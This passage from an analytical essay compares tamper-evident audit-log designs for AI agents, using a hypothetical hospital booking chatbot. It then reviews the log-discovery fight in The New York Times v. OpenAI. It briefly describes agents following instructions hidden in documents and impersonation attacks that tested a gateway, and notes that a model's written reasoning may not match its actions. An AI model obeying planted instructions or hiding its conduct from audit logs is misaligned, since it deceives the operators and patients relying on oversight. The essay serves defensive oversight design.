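*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a proxy sits between agents and their tools, and the tools refuse connections from anywhere else. If Eastmoor's booking system accepted requests only through such a proxy, Norvale's agent could not make an unlogged booking. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no measurements.

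A crash can also erase events, because a computer often holds new data in memory before writing it to disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much waiting for the disk slows logging. On one laptop-class processor running four tasks at once, a signed record took 142 microseconds without the wait and 16 milliseconds with it. The number of records per second fell from about 27,000 to 240. The Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds seem too short to include such a wait, so a crash could probably erase its most recent events. For a hospital chatbot, a delay of 16 milliseconds before each booking would be minor.

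Beshane's system gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. If Eastmoor keeps the receipts, it can later demand the matching records, and Norvale cannot claim that they never existed. A receipt contains a hash of the request but no text, so Eastmoor would not have to store another copy of the patient's words.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would also make the order of events clearer. Sharif wants high-risk systems to write one record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another afterwards. After a crash, an investigator could then see that the agent had permission to make a booking, even if there was no record of the result. For systems that need stronger evidence, Sharif recommends that a program other than the agent write the records. The paper is one person's unfinished draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force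 (IETF), which develops internet standards and has not adopted the draft as a standard.

### Hashes in place of contents

Sharif's format does not allow raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores hashes of them instead. Sharif writes that a hash of the full contents cannot be reversed, but because the format does not require a secret salt, an attacker could guess short entries, such as a patient number and a date. Beshane also warns about this weakness.

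Racioppi's design stores sensitive details as commitments, which Norvale could open later for an auditor. Even well-salted commitments might not keep those details secret, because the same record lists the result of every rule the proxy applied. If a rule allows bookings only in cardiology and the record shows that a booking passed, anyone who can read both knows the booking was in cardiology.

Kodathala's gateway can delete the contents of a log entry without breaking the hash chain, because it stores the encrypted contents separately from the fields that the chain covers. When the retention period ends, the gateway blanks the contents, keeps the row and logs the deletion. An auditor can still verify when the gateway made each decision and what it decided. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the gateway encrypts everything under one master key and doesn't destroy it, so anyone with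 that key can still read a backup made before the deletion.

Sharif's version preserves less evidence. Each hash covers a whole record, so replacing a record with a deletion notice breaks the link to the next one. The notice includes the old record's hash so that software can accept the break. But nobody can check the remaining fields against that hash, and the notice's result, "success", replaces the original action's result. An auditor can no longer tell whether the agent made the booking or a rule blocked it. Sharif also recommends keeping the hash of the deleted contents, which could let someone recover them by guessing.

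### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the chatbot chose cardiology for a patient who needed a lung specialist, this text might show that it misread a blood test or followed an instruction hidden in a document. It might also show that the chatbot considered the right clinic and rejected it. The text is therefore worth logging, as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

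Bindschaedler and colleagues record what the agent proposed to do, what it had read and what happened next, but not its reasoning. These records are often enough to find the error. Reasoning also varies between models, so a hospital that logged it and then changed models could end up with old and new records that it cannot compare.

The privacy objection seems stronger for patients than for companies. The Council of Europe's draft warns that these systems infer people's emotional states and vulnerabilities from limited information. In a reasoning log, such guesses become written statements. The chatbot might speculate that a patient drinks too much, judge this irrelevant and never mention it. The patient would not know to correct the guess, but an investigator, a thief or a court could read it years later. A model's written reasoning also does not always match what caused its action, so an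 investigator should compare it with the other evidence.

Sharif suggests an optional hash of the reasoning. If Norvale later produces the text, the hash proves that it is the original. But if nobody kept the text, the reasoning can't be recovered from the hash. A better compromise would be to encrypt the reasoning with its own key, delete it after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem, and require a stronger justification for opening it than for opening the rest of the event.

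### Whether agents need identifiers tied to people

An agent often has to identify who is giving it instructions. Suppose a stranger writes to the chatbot, claims to be a patient's doctor and asks for her results. If the chatbot accepts the claim without checking it, a rule that lets only doctors see results won't stop the stranger from getting them.

In Kodathala's system, every message carries a code calculated from the user's secret key, and the agent can act only with that user's permissions. Kodathala compared this with a version that checked only what the agent was trying to do. The full system blocked all nine attack scenarios, while the reduced version blocked four. In the five it missed, the attacker impersonated someone and used a tool that the real user needed. Kodathala built both versions, so the comparison shows the value of checking identity, not the quality of a competitor's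 product.

The drawback is that the log links every message to a person. It still may not settle a dispute with that person, because the gateway has a copy of each user's key and could have produced the code itself. If a patient denies confirming a booking, Norvale's log would prove little to a court. In Racioppi's design, the person or organisation responsible for an agent signs a document that lists what the agent may do. Nobody else can produce that signature, so it is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the signer authorised a type of action, not that a patient asked for this one.

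Agents also need identifiers so that investigators can follow a request from one agent to the next. An IETF draft on audit architecture argues that existing logs often don't connect what a user wanted with who passed on the request, who authorised it and what happened. Sharif recommends an identifier that stays the same when the agent restarts.

A permanent identifier for Eastmoor's reception agent reveals almost nothing about any one of the thousands of people it serves. But if a personal assistant that serves one person uses the same identifier at the hospital, the bank and a dating site, those organisations' logs together describe that person's life. Such an assistant should use a different pseudonym with each organisation, and its provider should reveal which pseudonyms belong to the same assistant only for a specific investigation. This makes it slower to trace harm across several services,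 but most investigations will involve only one or two.

The employees who supervise agents also appear in the logs. Sharif recommends identifying them by a pseudonym or role, and Racioppi allows an organisational role to authorise an agent. An accident investigator may still need the name, so Eastmoor would have to keep a separate list of who held each role and when.

### A public blockchain or an agreed witness

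Norvale has to publish its roots where it cannot change them. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a blockchain with signed files, transparency logs and timestamping services, and conclude that only the blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed in advance on whom to trust. This could be useful when agents from companies that have never dealt with each other exchange requests. The blockchain also preserves the roots if Norvale goes bankrupt.

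They concede that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for organisations that already have an agreed auditor, but they did not test these alternatives. The blockchain also requires arrangements in advance. An auditor has to know which blockchain account belongs to Norvale, and someone has to preserve the contents and proofs, because a root without them shows only that a log existed.

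The roots reveal nothing about patients, but their number and timing remain public permanently. As with records of training runs, competitors could use this information to track Norvale's activity unless Norvale publishes the roots at fixed times.

Racioppi plans to use timestamping services that meet the EU's rules for trust services. EU law presumes that their timestamps are accurate and that the data has not changed since, which could make them more useful in a European court than an entry on a blockchain. The law therefore partly replaces the agreement that two strangers would not have made in advance. But a timestamping service signs whatever it receives, so Norvale could get timestamps for two conflicting logs, and someone would still have to compare the logs' roots to detect the conflict.

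An IETF draft called AGTP-LOG has the platform that supervises the agents sign every statement, so an agent cannot forge its own record. The draft leaves the role of outside witnesses to a later version, and until then readers would have to trust the platform. Norvale and Eastmoor already have a contract, so they would do better to name a few witnesses in it than to use a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for companies that have no such relationship, particularly if they are in different countries.

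### Who holds the keys and how long the contents stay

In the Flight Recorder, Norvale holds all the keys. This keeps patients' data with a company that is already responsible for it, and the auditor gets only what an investigation needs. But Norvale can refuse to open an event or claim to have lost the key. If an outside auditor held the keys, Norvale could not obstruct an investigation, but the auditor could read everything.

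A court could also make Norvale hand over the batch key for the three disputed events. The recipient could then decrypt all 100 events in that batch, which may concern dozens of patients. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this, and promise selective disclosure only when the company cooperates in choosing what to show. With the master secret, the recipient could decrypt the entire log.

The same design makes deletion difficult. Destroying the key to event 416 achieves nothing, because Norvale can calculate it again from the batch key. Destroying the batch key is not enough either while the master secret still exists. Norvale would have to delete the encrypted contents, which would work only if nobody had kept a copy.

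Norvale could avoid both difficulties by choosing a random key for each event. The keys would add 32 bytes to each 512-byte event, or about 6%. Norvale could then destroy one key to erase one event, and no batch key would exist for a court to demand. But it would have to protect and back up a long list of keys, and a court could still ask for the whole list. Norvale and Eastmoor could also split each key so that neither could read an event alone. This would protect patients against a thief or a dishonest employee at either organisation, but it could delay an urgent investigation.

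The other way to limit exposure is to keep less data. Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems, twice the AI Act's minimum, because audits and investigations take time, and for six months for other systems. A longer period helps a patient who notices the harm late, but it also leaves everyone else's details available to thieves and courts for longer.

Norvale could keep some records longer than others. It could keep the decisions and hashes for years and delete most contents after a few months, as Kodathala's design allows. The investigator could then use the hashes to verify a copy that a patient or the hospital had kept, but not to recover a lost one. Norvale could keep the contents longer for actions that changed something, such as bookings, along with the documents listed in their context fields, and delete the contents of routine lookups sooner. But if an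 agent had opened a neighbour's file without doing anything with it, the investigator would find only the time and the name of the tool after that deletion.

### What companies and regulators ask for now

Companies already use products such as LangSmith and Langfuse to record agents' prompts and tool calls. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, these products help programmers find faults and rely on the company running the agent to be honest. Bindschaedler and colleagues also mention Microsoft's Purview, which keeps audit logs of people's interactions with the company's assistant, Copilot. It is unclear whether any large AI laboratory or major user of agents protects its logs with separate keys for each event or with outside witnesses.

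Agent logs also have no common format, which Sharif says makes it impossible to audit across systems from different vendors. Proposals differ on what a log should contain. Sharif would keep conversations out, while Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format that includes the messages themselves. Including them would make an accident much easier to reconstruct, but it would also put everything the patient wrote into the record.

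The Council of Europe's draft shows why privacy regulators want some logs kept. People cannot use their rights to see or correct their data if a system keeps no accessible record of what it did with the data. Rijo reports that the August version recommends that organisations list every model, tool, memory store and data flow in an agent system. It also recommends credentials that organisations can revoke at once, and human review before an agent does anything serious or irreversible. The reviewer must have real authority to stop the action.

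The guidelines would explain existing duties under the Council of Europe's data protection treaty without adding new ones. Its committee planned to adopt them at a meeting scheduled for 17–19 November 2026. The recommended list could be especially useful to auditors because it shows where records should exist. If Norvale's list includes a booking tool but the log contains no bookings, an auditor has reason to ask why, and can do so without reading any patient's data.

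## The dispute over ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A list of OpenAI's data stores might have shortened its dispute with *The New York Times*. The two have argued in court for more than two years about which records OpenAI holds and whether it can search them. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train language models. It also alleged that ChatGPT repeats passages from them to users, which the lawyers call regurgitation. Other publishers, including the *Daily News*, the Intercept and Ziff Davis, have brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together.

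ChatGPT's logs are the best evidence of how often it repeats articles, but they also contain what users wrote about their health, money and relationships. In US lawsuits, each side must share relevant evidence with the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The court therefore had to decide how many of the logged conversations the publishers' lawyers could read.

### The order to keep deleted chats

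OpenAI normally keeps a chat for 30 days after marking it for deletion. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes about evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would. In the resulting *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion.

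The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations, and that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it still had. Wang replied in an *Order* of 16 May that the deleted chats might be different, because someone who had used ChatGPT to read *Times* articles without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the preservation order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

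Wang assured OpenAI that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. But while the order was in force, OpenAI could not keep its promise to delete users' chats, because a company can delete data only if no court forbids it. Someone who deleted a chat about an illness in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by August, but OpenAI had to keep it. Crypto-erasure would not have helped, because destroying the encryption key is also a way of deleting the data.

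OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

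### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. In August 2025 they accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million and chose the conversations from a list of metadata. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, excluded temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan.

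The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers would receive the whole sample. The publishers said that OpenAI had agreed to this and changed its mind, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that a chat shares with an article. For the remaining chats, it would provide the results of classifiers, programs that label what a conversation is about. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant material, which for the sample means

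20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 to 20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200 conversations.

Judge Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. Wang reasoned that de-identification and a protective order, which restricts what the lawyers may do with the evidence, would together protect users. Wang also cited a California case in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily.

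In December, Wang added that every conversation in the sample was relevant. Conversations with copied text could support the publishers' claims, and the rest mattered to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI argues in that defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. This was a better reason than the comparison with Anthropic, because if OpenAI relies on what the other 99.99% of chats contain, the publishers need some way to check. Classifiers could have provided a rough check, but the publishers say OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining its classifiers.

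Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeals court decision, which said that a judge should not have ordered the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without limiting it to relevant ones. Stein considered the privacy interest in chats weaker, because users had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, he found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order gave users enough protection. But users had given their chats only to OpenAI, and a protective order does not stop a newspaper's lawyers from reading them.

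### Too little removed, then too much

OpenAI (2025) explained in its objection that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. The software was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the supposedly anonymous searches of 650,000 people. Two *Times* reporters identified one of them. AOL had grouped each person's searches under a number, which gave the reporters many clues to combine. A single chat contains fewer clues, but a long one about a rare illness or an unusual job could still identify its author.

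The version that OpenAI produced on 15 December 2025 had the opposite problem. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or

19,000,000,000 / 20,000,000 = 950 per conversation.

Wang called the data "unusable". The publishers complained that OpenAI had even removed links to their own websites and articles, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. Such links rarely identify the user, but they can show which article ChatGPT was using. As Xu and colleagues found with agent logs, automatic redaction can destroy evidence and still leave people identifiable.

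OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say many of their names and web addresses were still missing.

If OpenAI had replaced each redacted passage with a salted hash of its text, it could have shown the judge a few hundred of the original passages, chosen at random and checked against their hashes. That sample would have shown roughly how many redactions hid news links and how many hid personal details.

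### The publishers' allegations

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They relied mainly on testimony by an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, much of which is redacted in the public version of their motion. The publishers allege that OpenAI began work in 2022 on what became Project Giraffe, which included a filter to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By June 2023, they say, the company had assembled 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They also allege that it had another set of 10 million, and tools to search both the chats and its training data.

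OpenAI had told the court something different. In September 2024 it said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The publishers' lawyers and experts therefore had to travel to San Francisco and search the data on OpenAI's laptops in a closely controlled room. In November 2024 they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. In May 2025 Monaco said under oath that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content.

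The publishers also allege that OpenAI moved tens of billions of chats into compressed storage that it could not search. They say it deleted billions of others and almost all logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Some deletions allegedly continued after the May 2025 order. The publishers also say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion puts the total at over two million, or 10% of the sample, but the separate figures add up to only about 1.7 million, or 9%.

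Even a small number of replacements could distort the result if the missing chats were unusual. Suppose ChatGPT repeated an article in 1 of 100,000 ordinary chats but in 1 of 10,000 deleted ones. A sample with 19 million ordinary chats and one million deleted ones would contain

190 + 100 = 290 copies.

If OpenAI replaced the deleted chats with ordinary ones, the sample would contain 200, almost a third fewer. Nobody knows whether the deleted chats differed this much.

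Some of the criticism comes from the court. Wang found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" Monaco's first deposition and ordered a second one. In February 2026, Wang described OpenAI's compliance with the preservation order as an "ongoing issue". The claim that OpenAI deliberately misled the court is still only an allegation.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample as evidence, treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically repeated their work, and instruct the jury accordingly. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs. Under their proposal, they could still use the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT uses their articles.

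### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in August, saying the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. OpenAI called the conduct at issue routine for a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

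OpenAI had earlier argued that the 78 million chats came from the same body of data as the agreed sample and would add nothing new. It also said that Project Giraffe's tests addressed a different question from the publishers'. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the dataset had been available for inspection since April 2025. The publishers ask why OpenAI then spent months opposing its release.

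OpenAI's statements about its search tools may be partly compatible with the publishers' account, because searching 78 million prepared chats is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. That does not explain why OpenAI failed to mention the prepared chats while it negotiated over a new sample. The prepared chats could not have replaced the new sample entirely, because OpenAI had assembled them by June 2023 and the publishers acknowledge that they include no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online.

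After the publishers filed the motion, Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also waiting for a decision on whether the court could settle the copyright claims without a trial. The publishers say those claims cover 10.8 million works.

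### Privacy as a reason and as a shield

The publishers need the logs because copying can occur in a small share of chats and still be common overall. OpenAI has publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug". If 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contain relevant material, as the publishers estimate, ten billion conversations would include 100,000 to 600,000 such conversations.

In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI compared the plaintiffs' demand for ChatGPT logs to searching the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users in a lawsuit against Google. The comparison is fair when it comes to users' privacy. But unlike Google, which does not write its users' emails, ChatGPT writes half of every conversation, and the lawsuit is about what it writes.

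The users had no lawyer in the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or notified them. OpenAI spoke for them, but its interests differ from theirs. Two users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court could have appointed an independent lawyer to argue for the users.

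In November 2025 the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext". A company that invokes its users' privacy can be harder to challenge than one that invokes its own trade secrets, as xAI did in California, because innocent people may suffer if the court is wrong. This also makes the argument tempting to misuse. *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, from Bloomberg Law, reports the view of Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. The publishers also allege that soon after the lawsuit began, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying given in the *Times*'s complaint. If so, OpenAI was willing to search users' data when this helped its defence.

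However, OpenAI offered a narrower search, and the *Times* has used a similar argument itself. OpenAI pointed out to the court that the *Times* had resisted handing over 82,150 of its staff's AI chats, partly to protect its reporters' confidential work.

If a lawyer reads about a user's illness, that user loses privacy even if OpenAI objected to disclosure in order to hide evidence. A judge would therefore do better to look at each restriction separately than to focus on OpenAI's motives. OpenAI had a good reason to object to handing over 20 million full conversations, but hardly any reason to remove the publishers' web addresses.

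### Searching the chats in sealed hardware

The two sides could have agreed on a search program, inspected it, and run it inside sealed hardware. OpenAI would supply the 20 million chats unredacted, and the publishers would supply their articles and search terms encrypted. The program would release only the matches, so the lawyers would read perhaps 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI's objection mentioned the publishers' concern that a joint search might reveal their lawyers' confidential work. This design should meet that concern, because OpenAI would not see the search terms.

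Even with the hardware, someone would have to decide what counts as a match. If a match required only five identical words in a row, the program would flag common phrases such as "at the end of the". If a match required 50, the program would miss an article in which ChatGPT changed one word in every 40. It would also miss summaries, some of which might compete with the original article.

People would still have to read the matches for context. If a user pastes an article into a chat and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the answer repeats the article because the user supplied it. The program could check whether the same words appear in the question, but it could not always determine where the user got them or why the user included them.

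It is also difficult to find out what the search missed. If the lawyers read 1,000 random chats without a match and found no copying, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%,

which would allow for as many as 60,000 missed chats in the sample. To rule out a rate of 0.001%, they would have to read about 300,000. It would be better for the publishers to write 1,000 fake chats containing altered passages from their articles, add them to the data and see how many the program found.

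### A noisy count of matching answers

A noisy count would let the publishers measure copying without reading any chats. If the program found 200 matches and added as much noise as in Norvale's monthly error counts, the publishers would probably see a number between 170 and 230. This is accurate enough to test OpenAI's claim that copying is rare. Using a sample already creates about as much uncertainty as the noise does, and the noise adds little to it.

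The publishers could not get a useful count for each of their 10.8 million works, because most works would have no matches and the noise would hide the few that had any. A jury also could not tell from a count which passage ChatGPT repeated, or whether the user had pasted it in. A count could have helped the parties decide early whether a detailed search was worth doing, but it could not replace the conversations as evidence.

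### Committing to the logs before the dispute

Neither a sealed search nor a noisy count shows whether OpenAI supplied the right chats. OpenAI could have made this possible to check by publishing a Merkle root of each day's logs from the start of the lawsuit. The publishers could then have chosen entries by number, and OpenAI would have had to prove that each chat it produced was the one chosen. This would have exposed any replacement. The hashes for ten billion chats would take up 320 gigabytes, which is very little storage for a company of OpenAI's size.

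Deletion notices would have shown how many chats OpenAI deleted at users' request and how many for other reasons. A dated record of its datasets could have revealed the 78 million chats if OpenAI had entered them. But hashes cannot restore deleted text, so the court still would not know whether people who copied articles were more likely to delete their chats.

To answer that question, OpenAI would have had to search the chats before deleting them, which the publishers say they requested early in the case. During the 30 days before deletion, a sealed program could have checked each chat and saved the matches, and OpenAI could have deleted the rest. If deleted chats matched at the publishers' estimated rate, OpenAI would have kept at most 6 in 100,000 of them, while the preservation order required it to keep them all. But the two sides would have had to agree on search terms before they knew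 much about how ChatGPT repeats articles, and they could not have searched the deleted chats again with better terms.
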